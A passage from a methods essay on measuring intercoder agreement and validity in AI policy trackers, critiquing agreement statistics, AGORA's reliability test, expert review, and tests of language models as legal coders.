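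Kappa can also mislead, because it can be very low even when coders usually agree, if the sample has few cases that test the code. In *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 study of legal reasoning, two annotators rating the form of case summaries gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet their kappa was −0.11. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports a kappa of exactly 0 in some tests where one annotator gave the same answer every time. Kappa is always 0 in such cases, unless the other annotator also gives only that answer, which leaves it undefined. These low values don't show that the annotators were careless, because the samples contained too few cases of one kind to show whether they could tell the two apart.

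Verbal labels make the confusion worse. Landis and Koch's widely used scale calls a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary. They also recommended the cut-offs as a guide. Vach and Gerke warn against using the scale for AC1. If it were used, agreement would count as "almost perfect" both for the coders in the original example and for the coders who never agreed on a yes.

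### What to report for rare codes

Few provisions contain evaluation mandates or incident-reporting duties, and people quote the number of yes codes. For codes like these, a tracker should publish the four counts, the agreement on yes cases, and kappa or alpha with a confidence interval. It can also report AC1, but not as the main statistic. Readers can use the four counts to calculate whichever statistic they prefer. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) recommends choosing the main statistic in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one afterwards, and reporting at least one alternative.

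Comparing coders' totals does not measure their agreement, because similar totals can include different provisions. In the example, one coder found 12 mandates and the other found 10, but only six provisions are on both lists.

Shared noes sometimes matter. Menzner and Leidner describe engineers who check an aircraft against a list of possible defects, where most boxes should stay empty and confirming that is part of the job. The same is true of a tracker that publishes confirmed absences, meaning findings that a completed search turned up no provision of a given kind. Such a tracker should also report agreement on "no" cases, 2d ÷ (2d + b + c), which is 0.97 in the example.

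A tracker with many codes should report agreement for each one separately, because codes that nobody uses raise the average. In a worked example by Menzner and Leidner, three annotators choose from 31 types of bias in news sentences. For one sentence, an annotator picks two types and the other two annotators pick neither. The three still agree on 89% of the decisions, because they all leave most of the types blank. Similarly, two people who each gave a document ten of AGORA's 77 codes, with none in common, would agree on 57 of the 77 decisions, or 74%.

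### How many provisions a test needs

For a rare code, the precision of an agreement estimate depends mainly on how many yes cases the sample contains. In the example, which has 200 provisions, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.26 to 0.78. The interval for agreement on yes cases, which is based on 16 provisions, is nearly the same. The coders could be poor or quite good, and the sample is too small to show which. Coding 800 provisions would halve the width of the interval, and estimating kappa to within 0.10 either way would take roughly 1,400.

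Sample sizes borrowed from other fields can therefore mislead. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, took its sample size of 59 from a published table for testing kappa against a value of 0.50. In a sample of 59 provisions, a coder like those in the example would find about three evaluation mandates.

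A team can get more yes cases with less work by searching for text likely to contain them. Thalken and colleagues chose half of their paragraphs because they contained words that suggested one style or the other, such as "dictionary" for the formal style and "legislative history" for the grand style. A tracker team could choose half its test sample from provisions that contain words like "test", "audit" or "assess".

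But most of the statistics then describe the enriched sample instead of the statutes as a whole. In the last row of the table above, removing 150 provisions that neither coder marked lowers kappa from 0.52 to 0.42 and AC1 from 0.94 to 0.70, although no coder changed an answer. Agreement on yes cases stays the same, which is another reason to prefer it. Even this statistic will be too high if the search words pick out the obvious mandates and miss the oddly worded ones. The sample therefore needs some provisions without the search words, and the team should give those more weight in proportion to how many it left out.

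The production rechecks have the same problem. If coders label 500 provisions a month and a second person checks 50 of them, each month's check will contain about three yes codes from each coder. A team should combine several months of checks before deciding that agreement has fallen.

### AGORA's reliability test

Few AI policy trackers publish any measure of agreement, but AGORA, the Georgetown archive, does. Arnold and colleagues had two pairs of annotators, with no person in both pairs, decide on all 77 codes for the same 21 documents. They report an average "Guilford's g" of 91.4, ranging from 71.4 to 1 across the codes, and an average "Gwet's AC1" of .83, ranging from .43 to 1. They describe the agreement as variable but generally substantial.

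These labels can't both be right. Guilford's g is the G index, which subtracts a baseline of 0.5. For yes-or-no codes, AC1 subtracts a baseline of 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. A lower baseline gives a higher score, so AC1 can't fall below G. If G averaged 0.914, AC1 would have to average at least 0.914, but its published average is 0.83. The lowest scores also conflict, because a code with an AC1 of 0.43 can't have a G of 0.714 or more.

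The numbers are consistent if "g" is plain percent agreement and "AC1" is the G index. Doubling 0.914 and subtracting 1 gives 0.83. The same calculation for the lowest figure, 71.4% (15 of 21 documents), gives 0.43. This reading would also explain why most of the "g" figures look like percentages.

It is unlikely that the .83 is a real AC1 and only the other label is wrong. For any code with some disagreement, AC1 equals G only if the annotators apply the code to exactly half the documents. AGORA documents have 10.2 codes on average, or 13% of the 77. At that rate, 91.4% agreement would give an AC1 of about 0.89. All of this is an inference from the published figures, which the underlying codes could confirm or refute.

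If the inference is correct, the two pairs disagreed on about 139 of 1,617 decisions, or between six and seven per document. That is a lot if the test documents had the usual number of codes, about ten each, in which case agreement on yes cases was around 0.68. For someone who downloads every document with a particular tag, that figure is a better guide than 91.4%.

The test also compared codes that each pair of readers had already settled on together, because the second of AGORA's two readers discusses any disagreements with the first. This is a sensible way to check the published data, which come from the same process, but it doesn't show how often two people agree when they code independently. That rate is probably lower, since a second reader catches slips, and it is the one that would show which definitions are unclear.

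With 21 documents, the results for individual codes are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 21 runs from 48% to 89%. A code that applies to 13% of documents would turn up in about three of the 21, and some of the 77 codes may not have turned up at all. Both pairs would have left any such code blank every time and scored a perfect 1 on it. The paper gives only averages and ranges, not the agreement on individual codes such as "evaluation".

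### Agreement in other legal coding

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students did work similar to a tracker's. They read 188 debt-collection cases from Los Angeles and decided whether each met seven legal requirements, following detailed guidelines that lawyers and court staff had revised several times. On five of the requirements, percent agreement was between 0.88 and 0.97 and kappa was between 0.50 and 0.77. Percent agreement was higher on whether the chain of ownership was complete than on the debtor's address (0.97 against 0.95), but kappa was lower (0.65 against 0.77). On the other two requirements, every student decided that every case met them, so agreement was 1.00 and kappa was undefined.

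Worledge and colleagues calculated these figures from the students' separate answers, then had a third student code each case and used the majority answer as the final label. This gives better labels without hiding how often individuals disagree. It would also suit a tracker's rare codes, where a third reading adds little work if the third person reads only provisions that at least one of the first two coders marked.

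Lawyers don't necessarily agree more than students do. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, judged invented documentation for high-risk AI systems. After a training session on the EU's AI Act, they rated 120 excerpts, with three people scoring each one from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with a given article. Alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. In the worst case, a credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

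Much of the disagreement came from two people, one who tended to score about 0.9 points low and another who tended to score 0.6 points high. Without them alpha would have been 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept all the scores because dropping people after seeing the results would have made the agreement look better than it was. A pilot could catch this kind of problem. If one coder says yes twice as often as another on the same provisions, the team can find out why before production coding starts, and may be able to fix it with a clearer rule about doubtful cases.

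Agreement can be modest even when the task involves little legal judgement. For *The GELATO Dataset for Legislative NER* (Flynn, Obiso and Newman, 2026), three annotators marked the names of people, organisations, laws, government programmes and similar things in 131 bills from the US Congress. Two of them marked each bill, and then all three settled the differences together. Before that discussion, the three pairs had F1 scores of 62.5, 73.5 and 79.7 out of 100. Between two coders, F1 is calculated the same way as agreement on yes cases. Flynn and colleagues call the agreement high and say it confirms that their guidelines are clear, but one pair's score of 62.5 is weak support for that. Each pair also worked on different bills, so it is unclear whether that pair was less consistent or had harder bills. Having all three annotators mark a few of the same bills would have shown which.

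F1 is also the natural choice for a tracker whose coders find the duties themselves instead of judging a prepared list of provisions. Kappa, alpha, G and AC1 need a count of the units that neither coder marked, and no such count exists when coders decide where each duty begins and ends. The team needs a rule for when two marked passages count as the same duty. If one coder records testing before release and retesting after changes as a single duty and the other records two, a strict rule would match none of these records, while a looser one would match the single record to one of the two and count the other as missed.

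## Checking that agreed codes match the law

Coders who work from the same bad rule or incomplete extract make the same mistakes, so a tracker also has to compare its codes with something its coders didn't produce, such as a lawyer's reading or a regulator's guidance.

### Four ways to agree on a wrong code

A definition in another section can narrow a duty so much that it applies to no one. Suppose an act requires developers to test every "covered model" before release, and defines a covered model as one trained with more computation than any company has yet used. Coders who read only the testing section will all record an evaluation mandate. To catch this, a coder should replace each defined term with its definition and then name a real company and model that the duty covers. If no such company and model exist, the coder should record that the duty has no effect yet.

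An exemption can also leave a duty covering no one. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but Article 27 exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a set of 110 test questions about the Act, includes a case in which a contractor licenses an AI system, retrains it on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The reference answer, which draws on five articles and an annex, includes this exemption. Coders can check for such gaps by listing everyone the duty seems to cover, crossing out each exempt group and seeing who is left. They may have to look outside the act. South Korea's AI Framework Act, for example, leaves the content of its defence exemption to a presidential decree.

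To check whether a penalty is missing, the coder should try to complete the sentence "If the company doesn't do this, ___ can ___ under section ___." Drafters often put penalties in a separate section or another act, so coders should look there before entering "none stated". Of the 27 incident-reporting provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only three state both a reporting period and a consequence for missing it. A provision with no penalty still creates a duty, but nobody should describe that duty as enforceable.

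Keywords can mislead coders when a provision contains the expected words but describes a different action. A Michigan statute lets the state share information with the US Department of Agriculture for the food stamp programme. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested software on state unemployment laws, and the software misread this provision as authority to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Coders can catch this error by writing out who must or may do what, using the statute's own verb. Here the verb is "share", so the code for deductions does not apply.

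### Comparing codes with outside evidence

Lawyers who practise in a jurisdiction know its court decisions, terms of art and the other statutes that affect a duty. They should code a sample of provisions, including some that the coders marked "no", without seeing the tracker's answers, since it is easier to approve a code than to notice that it is wrong. The tracker should also show which codes a lawyer has reviewed, much as the Emerging Technology Observatory flags the AGORA records that a second annotator has not yet checked.

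Asking more than one lawyer is worthwhile, because even experienced lawyers can disagree. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) measured how consistently legal staff identified issues in contracts, using Cronbach's alpha, on which 1 means perfect consistency. Outsourced legal staff scored 1, junior lawyers 0.77 and senior lawyers 0.72. Senior lawyers may have agreed least because experienced lawyers see more possible problems or weigh them differently.

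A regulator's guidance is good evidence of how it will apply a duty, and the examples in the guidance make useful test cases. If a regulator writes that a review of published research satisfies a duty to assess a model, a tracker shouldn't list that duty as compulsory testing. But regulators can change their guidance without a legislative vote, and courts can reject it. Coders should keep the statute's own wording, cite the guidance next to the code, and note whether the guidance is final. Codes checked against draft rules, such as Colorado's, will need checking again when the final rules appear.

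Another tracker can serve as a check if its staff coded the laws independently. The comparison has to be bill by bill. Suppose one tracker lists 40 evaluation mandates, another lists 38, and 30 appear on both lists. A lawyer reads the 18 disputed entries and confirms seven of the first tracker's ten and five of the second's eight. The first tracker has three false entries and at least five omissions. The lawyer should also read some of the 30 shared entries, because both staffs may have coded the same safe harbour as a mandate.

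Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling a survey of state unemployment insurance laws. Afane and colleagues used this survey as the answer key for 1,647 yes-or-no questions, which their software answered from the statutes. In 181 cases the software reported a provision that was not in the survey. The researchers checked all 181 and found that 135 were real provisions the government's lawyers had missed. Correcting the answer key raised the software's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

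Experts' reference labels can therefore be wrong too, especially where experts had to find provisions scattered across fifty legal codes. Afane and colleagues attribute the omissions to unusual wording, rules placed in definitions or cross-references, and the scale of the work. Their corrections also need care, because some of the team had helped build the software, and they counted a Minnesota programme as "functionally equivalent" to the type they were looking for, which another lawyer might dispute. The corrected labels also still omit any provisions that both the lawyers and the software missed.

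Many of the software's 44 reasoning errors came from unclear questions. For example, Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula that applies only to claims from before October 2000, and the question didn't specify whether expired rules counted. Some of the 69 provisions that the software missed were in regulations or policy, as in Utah, and the software searched only statutes. Before counting differences between two trackers as errors, a team should check that both cover the same dates and kinds of document.

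Coders can also search for counterexamples to their own codes. For a "yes", they should try to describe a company that obeys the law without doing what they coded as required. For California's SB 53, one example is the developer whose safety framework consists of a committee reading published research. For "no" codes, they can reread a random sample.

Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) checked for missed examples in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, a study of French court decisions that apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it. After a language model had picked out likely examples, legal experts read 100 of the passages it had rejected. None qualified, which puts the share of wrongly rejected passages below about 3%. The same limit in a tracker would still allow up to 30 missed duties among 1,000 provisions coded "no".

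### How the twenty-jurisdiction study checked its codes

Schwab and colleagues relied mainly on written rules and outside experts. To decide which documents belonged in the study, they put each one through eight steps:

1. Confirm the jurisdiction.
2. Check whether the document defines general-purpose AI or a narrower class, such as generative AI.
3. Check whether it is a national strategy or similar plan. If so, skip the next step.
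4. Check that at least one passage directs an identified actor to do something.
5. Look for provisions that respond to risks specific to general-purpose AI in the study's four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting.
6. Exclude documents that have expired, been withdrawn or been wholly replaced.
7. Classify the document's legal form.
8. Record the decision.

A document needs to pass only one of steps 2 and 5, but researchers still apply step 5 to documents that passed step 2 because it determines which provisions they code. In step 5, they first look for provisions on loss of control of AI, or on AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Otherwise they might reject a law written in general terms before reaching such a provision. A document that mentions general-purpose AI only as background fails this step.

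The team published twelve examples of excluded documents, noting the step at which each one failed, so readers can challenge the scope decisions. The codes are harder to challenge because the team shares its records of individual provisions only on request.

A search may find nothing because there is no law or because the search was inadequate. Schwab and colleagues use two codes to distinguish these cases. A researcher could record a "confirmed absence" for a jurisdiction and area only after examining every type of source, from official gazettes to the websites of the relevant regulators, and sending a report to an outside expert who knew of no further document. If the search was incomplete or the researcher had doubts, they recorded "coverage uncertain", and the team had to investigate further or have two researchers validate the result. South Africa has confirmed absences in all four areas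 because the only candidate, a draft national policy, was withdrawn in April 2026.

The rule is a good one, and other trackers should copy it, but the published figures don't fit it. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas make 80 combinations, or 92 if the separately listed subnational units and domestic rules are counted too. The study has 205 confirmed absences, 78 of them for incident reporting. The most likely explanation is that researchers also recorded an absence for each document that lacked a provision, since the 78 absences and 27 provisions for incident reporting make 105 records, close to the study's 101 documents. If so, we can't learn much about how many countries lack a reporting duty by comparing 78 with 27, because a duty missing from one document may be in another. The count of jurisdictions is more useful. Ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own.

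The 205 absences and 382 provisions account for all 587 records, so none was still marked "coverage uncertain" at publication. That is a strong result for a team that relied partly on machine translation for Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that native speakers or a better-funded team might find provisions in some cases recorded as absences.

Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and through written reports for the other seventeen. When an expert contradicted a code proposed by a language model, the team used the expert's view. This is better evidence of validity than most trackers offer. But the experts were reviewing finished reports, which makes errors easier to overlook, and the study doesn't give the number of codes they changed. The review also did not resolve the contradiction over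 whether Article 30 of the Korean act binds model developers.

### What the rerun showed

Twelve documents passed the scope test only because they define generative AI or a similar narrow class. Those definitions describe what a system produces and do not mention traits such as scale or the ability to do many tasks. Admitting documents on this basis could by itself produce one of the study's main findings, that governments regulate the outputs and uses of AI more than the models themselves.

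Schwab and colleagues therefore repeated the main analysis without the twelve documents, which contain 12% of the provisions. They report that the pattern "still holds, and sharpens", but their explanation supports only "still holds". The excluded documents were mostly about deploying or using AI tools, so removing them shifts the remaining provisions towards models, which should weaken the pattern. The documents were also disproportionately non-binding, but even if all of their roughly 46 provisions were, removing them would raise the binding share only from 22% to 25%. The conclusion that few rules bind is therefore safe, but Schwab and colleagues should have published the figures from before and after the exclusion.

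The rerun tests one decision about scope, so it can't show whether another researcher would have assigned the same codes. One of five researchers handled each jurisdiction, and neither the main text nor the appendices report intercoder agreement. A second researcher had to validate records marked low-confidence, but this check would have missed mistakes in the other records. If one researcher interpreted "evaluation" more broadly than the others, that researcher's jurisdictions would appear to have more evaluation rules. Having a colleague independently recode two documents from each researcher, ten in all, would have given at least a rough idea of how much their coding differed.

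### Counts, strength and borrowed categories

Schwab and colleagues normally create one record per section, so they warn that their counts show where governance content is dense, not where obligations are strong. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions and South Korea has 16. But none of the UK's 12 binding provisions imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model, while Korea has binding assessment duties that apply to developers. Ranking the countries by number of provisions would put them in the wrong order for anyone interested in duties on developers.

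Scoring how thoroughly a text covers a topic doesn't show what the text legally requires. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, rated how thoroughly 684 US federal documents covered various risks and sectors. To earn the top score for a risk, a document had to describe governance measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. A one-sentence ban would probably score lower than a page of detailed suggestions. They also gave narrow documents the same weight as major executive actions, and they caution that their scores reflect detail, not whether the governance measures work.

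The study's categories also favour the EU, whose AI Act helped to shape them. Schwab and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by setting a lower threshold for systemic risk than the EU does and by accepting definitions of narrower classes of AI. These changes admit more rules from elsewhere, but only on the same four subjects. A country that regulated AI mainly through compensation for victims would still appear to have almost no AI rules. Researchers could test for this by asking experts in each country to list its most important AI rules before seeing the categories, then counting the rules that fit none of them.

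### What the text can't show

Coding a statute perfectly doesn't show whether anyone obeys or enforces it. Schwab and colleagues learned how the rules work in practice only from their experts. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but according to one interviewee, chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. Like the Emirati central bank's guidance, the recommendation seems to influence behavior without being binding. Binding rules can also have little effect, and 27 of the 39 absolute bans in the study include no mechanism for detecting a breach.

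A tracker can record enforcement separately by linking each duty to dated evidence, such as investigations, fines and the number of incident reports a regulator has received. It shouldn't label a duty "not enforced" just because there have been no fines. Companies may all be complying, the regulator may lack staff, or nobody may have noticed the breaches.

### Whether a legal code has one right answer

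Some legal scholars would object that checking codes against the law assumes the law has one settled meaning. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that legal concepts have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Floro and colleagues use this idea to explain why two legally trained experts agreed on only 66.6% of 1,015 pairs of passages and articles, with a kappa of 0.33. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) attributes some disagreements about types of legal argument to theory that is imprecise when applied to real judgments. In that study, an arbiter settled each dispute by choosing one of the labels the annotators had proposed. The chosen label could still be wrong, and the right one may not have been among the choices.

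The French figures make law look more contested than it usually is, because a language model had already judged all 1,015 pairs to be matches, so the experts saw few easy cases. In 256 of the 339 disputed pairs, the same expert said yes and the other said no. A third expert then decided "no" in 314 of the 339. At least some of the dispute was therefore about how strict to be, which a clearer rule could reduce. Strictness can't explain all of it, because the other 83 disagreements ran the opposite way.

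Most fields in a tracker have a right answer. New York's amended RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, so a coder who enters 15 days has made a mistake. The objection is stronger for questions such as whether a duty to implement protocols that "assess" risk requires a company to assess each model. Competent lawyers can disagree about that until a court decides, and a majority vote among coders wouldn't settle it.

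It helps to separate disputes about the law from disputes about the code. The people who write the codebook can decide whether an audit of a company counts as an "evaluation", but whether Illinois's SB 315 requires the auditor to examine individual test results is a question of Illinois law. For legal questions, a tracker could add the value "contested", which, unlike "unclear", would mean that a legal reviewer has looked at the provision and found at least two defensible readings. The reviewer should write down the argument for each reading, so that "contested" doesn't become a way to avoid hard decisions. The tracker should report totals both with and without the contested duties, and coders should revisit those duties whenever a court or regulator rules on the point.

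## What tests show about language models as coders

Few tracker teams have enough lawyers to check every code, and language models read laws much faster and more cheaply than people do. Some trackers therefore use models for part of the coding. In tests, models have applied some codes about as well as trained people and others badly, and a good average score can hide the poor results on individual codes.

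### How a machine coding pipeline works

A program first splits each law into sections and attaches the definitions each section uses, the provisions it cites and any exemptions from it. Short documents can go to the model whole. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino, 2025) studied how websites changed their privacy policies when Switzerland revised its privacy law in 2023. It used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to read each policy whole, so that the model could connect related passages. That may work less well for a 100-page statute, because models tend to get worse as prompts get longer.

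The prompt then gives the model the codebook, including the near misses and the instruction for doubtful cases. Nenadic and colleagues gave the model the same questions, rules and edge cases that their human annotators used, plus examples of "yes" and "no" answers. They also made it reply in a fixed format with one field per question, which stopped it from skipping questions or adding categories.

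The model should quote the text that justifies each "yes". *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) includes a prompt that requires this for policy documents. For each activity it finds, the model must give a page number, a verbatim excerpt, a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.6, the model must also name the next best category.

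A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the law, which catches invented quotations, but it can't tell whether they support the code. For example, the codebook lists a duty to hand over "any test results" on request as a near miss for an evaluation mandate. If a model wrongly coded that duty as a mandate, its quotation would still pass the check. A reviewer who sees the quotation next to the code can spot the error in seconds. Quotations don't help reviewers find missed duties, because a model has nothing to quote when it codes a provision "no", so reviewers still need to sample those provisions.

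The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so the pipeline should run it several times. If a model marks a provision as an evaluation mandate in only three of five runs, a person should decide how to code it. Nenadic and colleagues noticed no instability when they repeated runs on identical inputs. Stable answers can still be wrong, because a model that misreads a definition is likely to misread it every time.

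People then review the uncertain codes and samples of the rest. The tracker should keep the model's original answer, the quotation, the reviewer's decision, the prompt and the exact model version, because changing the prompt or the model can change the codes.

### Three jobs for a model

The three projects in the table use models for progressively larger parts of the work.

| Project | What the model produces | Who decides the codes |
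|---|---|---|
| AGORA | draft summaries | one human annotator, then a second |
| Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty jurisdictions | draft records for much of the dataset | researchers, with outside experts |
| MIT AI Governance Map | the codes themselves, for more than 1,000 documents | the model, with spot-checks by people |

AGORA's approach is the most cautious. The Emerging Technology Observatory uses a commercial model to summarise each document and segment, and it flags summaries that no person has reviewed so that users can filter them out. The flag matters because the archive publishes records as soon as screeners accept them, often before an annotator has read the text. A bad summary may mislead someone skimming the archive, but it doesn't directly change the number of documents tagged "evaluation". It could affect the tags indirectly if an annotator reads the summary first and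 then looks for the themes it mentions. Hiding the summary until the annotator has finished tagging would prevent this. The Observatory may have models propose tags for segments in the future, which would increase the risk.

Schwab and colleagues used models to help extract provisions, but every record includes the provision's exact text, and researchers could code a risk only if they could point to a specific passage. Automated formulas checked that the records followed the database's structural rules. For languages that nobody on the team read well, such as Korean and Hebrew, the researchers had the translations converted back into the original language and asked experts to resolve any differences.

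Models are often confident in their mistakes, and the extra check on low-confidence records misses those errors, so a random sample of the other records needs the same check. The most useful figure to publish would be the share of proposed codes that researchers changed in each field. A share near zero could mean that the model was very accurate or that the reviewers weren't paying attention.

### The MIT pilot and its six documents

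Mylius, Slattery and colleagues announced the pilot for the MIT map in October 2025, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. According to CSET, which worked on the pilot with the MIT team, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA. The MIT AI Risk Repository's April 2026 update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, extended the work to more than 1,000 documents and six sets of categories, including risks, sectors and stages of an AI system's life.

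Hung and colleagues, who used the results to study federal policy, add that the six documents came from several US jurisdictions and that the pilot compared costs as well as agreement. They call Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best-performing of the five models. Neither their account nor CSET's gives agreement figures, so readers can't tell from them whether the model was nearly as good as the reviewers or only better than the other four.

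Six documents are enough to expose a model that ignores the instructions, invents quotations or costs too much, but too few to show how often a model makes less obvious mistakes. Even if a model classified all six correctly, its overall error rate could be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Rare categories are even harder to test. Of the 24 risks in Hung and colleagues' study, 15 appear in fewer than one in six of the 684 federal documents, according to the model's own codes. A random sample of six would therefore contain, on average, less than one example of each of those 15. The model found "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact with one another, in only nine of the documents, so a random sample of six would probably include none. The team may have picked documents that covered more risks than a random sample would. But the archive also contains foreign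 laws and technical standards, and a test on six American documents can't show how well a model handles those.

The team has since changed its method. learnbydoingwithsteven (2026), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary of the April update, reports that a three-point scale replaced the original five-point one because it was more reliable, and that the team rewrote its prompts to make the model less overconfident. Hung and colleagues print the new scale for risks:

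- 1: the document doesn't mention the risk
- 2: it mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, and describes no specific measures
- 3: it describes comprehensive measures with clear procedures

A scale with fewer points probably makes ratings more consistent, but some of the improvement is automatic, because two raters who answer at random agree more often with three choices than with five.

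### The "governance failure" error

One of the MIT project's 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning that regulation and oversight are too weak or too slow to keep up with AI. Under the scoring rules, a document that describes ordinary governance structures counts only if it explains how those structures might fail. The model nevertheless marked this risk in 267 of the 684 federal documents, or 39%. It rated 107 of them as giving the risk "good coverage", more than for any other risk.

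This seems to have happened because laws and policies often use words such as "oversight" and "risk management", which the model treated as signs that a document was about governance failing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now warns on its website that the model's understanding of the governance failure category "is not correct enough" to support the finding that it is among the most covered risks. CSET had listed that finding first among the pilot's preliminary results in October 2025.

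The pilot may have included too few documents that would have tested for the problem, or the team may have noticed it and underestimated its effect. The error remained in later work. Hung and colleagues list governance failure among the four most frequently mentioned risks, and it also affects the scores they use to compare sectors. They reran the analysis without "AI welfare and rights", which no document mentions. Leaving out governance failure as well would have been at least as useful.

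The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find too much coverage wherever governance language appears, and that its scores show "broad patterns rather than precise measurements". Another likely example of this overcounting is "competitive dynamics", the risk that an AI race leads developers to release unsafe systems, which the model found in 251 of the federal documents. Federal policy often mentions American competitiveness without treating it as a danger, and the model rated the coverage as minimal in 210 of the 251. The published counts can't confirm that the model overcounted here, but reading 30 of the 251 documents could test this.

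Two definitions are swapped in Hung and colleagues' appendix. The one under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" is about cyberweapons and other weapons, and the one under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" is about fraud. If only the printed table is wrong, the results are unaffected. But if the titles are also swapped in the data, some findings change meaning. For example, the study reports that only 20% of federal documents on fraud mention the finance sector, and presents this as a gap. The 20% would then describe documents on cyberattacks and weapons, where a low figure is less surprising.

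Human coders would probably have asked why the definition of fraud was about weapons. A model in a pipeline can report such a mismatch only if its answer format allows it, so the format should include a field for problems with the codebook.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative bases its current map on a copy of AGORA from March 23, 2026. It uses spot-checks to find misclassified documents and improve the tool, but has not yet completed a systematic validation study. Until it does, the map is useful for finding documents to read but not for counting them. A total such as 267 could be too high by a few documents or by more than 200.

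### When five models give five answers

The MIT team used one model throughout. Semitsu and colleagues at Japan's AI Safety Institute tested how much the choice of model matters. They compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with each of nine other documents, including South Korea's AI Framework Act and the US government's AI action plan. For each of 15 activities, such as red-teaming or sharing information about incidents, a model rated how similar the two documents were from 0 to 5. Five models did this with identical prompts and settings, and their scores differed substantially, especially on measures for labelling AI-generated content.

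Three AI safety researchers rated two of the nine pairs of documents by hand. The models' scores were between one and two points away from theirs on average. Semitsu and colleagues contrast this with high agreement among the researchers, but the researchers' published scores differ from one another by about 0.8 points on average, and by almost a full point on the second pair. The models were further from the researchers than the researchers were from each other, but by less than this contrast suggests.

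The researchers' agreement may also be too high, because they saw machine-written summaries and comparisons before scoring. Three people reading the full documents separately might have agreed less.

Semitsu and colleagues suggest that the models did badly partly because the prompt contained no worked examples or detailed rules for choosing a score. The question "How similar are these documents on transparency?" is also much vaguer than "Does this section require a report within a fixed period?", so the study probably overstates how much models would disagree about narrow duties. All five models were from 2025 and were either fairly small or openly downloadable, so the study also doesn't show how much the strongest current models would disagree.

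### A test against a statute-based codebook

Nenadic and colleagues asked much narrower questions. They turned disclosure duties from EU and Swiss privacy law into yes-or-no questions about a website's privacy policy, such as whether it mentions the right to have data erased. They chose duties that people could assess fairly objectively and dropped a question about data protection officers because websites used inconsistent terms. Three annotators refined the codebook until Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.67 on every question, then coded 120 policies, 30 each in German, French, Italian and English.

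GPT-5 had an F1 score above 0.90 on most questions in most languages. It did much worse on automated decision-making, the rarest disclosure, which 15 of the 120 policies mention. Its F1 there was 0.73 in German and French, 0.60 in English and 0.33 in Italian. These scores are very uncertain because each language has only three or four true cases. With three true cases, missing one and wrongly marking one other policy lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

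GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.40 higher than GPT-5 on this question in English and 0.33 higher in Italian. Nenadic and colleagues still chose GPT-5, which was cheaper and likely to remain available for longer. That was reasonable for a study of several disclosures, most of them common. A tracker team that cares mainly about evaluation mandates, which are rare, could easily choose the wrong model by comparing average scores.

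The test is also easier than coding a statute. Its codes record whether a privacy policy mentions something, such as the right to erasure, so they are closer to mention codes than to duty codes. The model didn't have to decide whether a cross-reference removed the right for many of the people it seemed to cover. The study shows that a model can follow a precise codebook in four languages, but not that it can find legal duties.

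### How coding choices change conclusions

Researchers often use codes to test a claim, for example that one group of states regulates AI more than another. A model's errors can create a false difference between the groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 bills, 100 of which contain an evaluation mandate. A model finds all of these mandates, but it also wrongly marks 13% of the other bills in the first group and 7% in the second, because the first group's bills are longer and contain more governance language. The model counts 217 mandates in the first group and 163 in the second. It codes about 88% of the bills in the first group correctly and 94% in the second, yet the false difference is large enough to pass a standard significance test.

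*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion ("LLM hacking"). The study had 18 models produce more than 13 million labels for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels in 2,361 realistic hypothesis tests. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest did so about half the time. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65%, with some models and settings, for classifying a text's ideology or how it frames an issue.

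By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the false hypotheses and hide 98.1% of the real effects. Someone can also bias results this way without noticing, by trying four prompts and keeping the one that gives the most plausible result.

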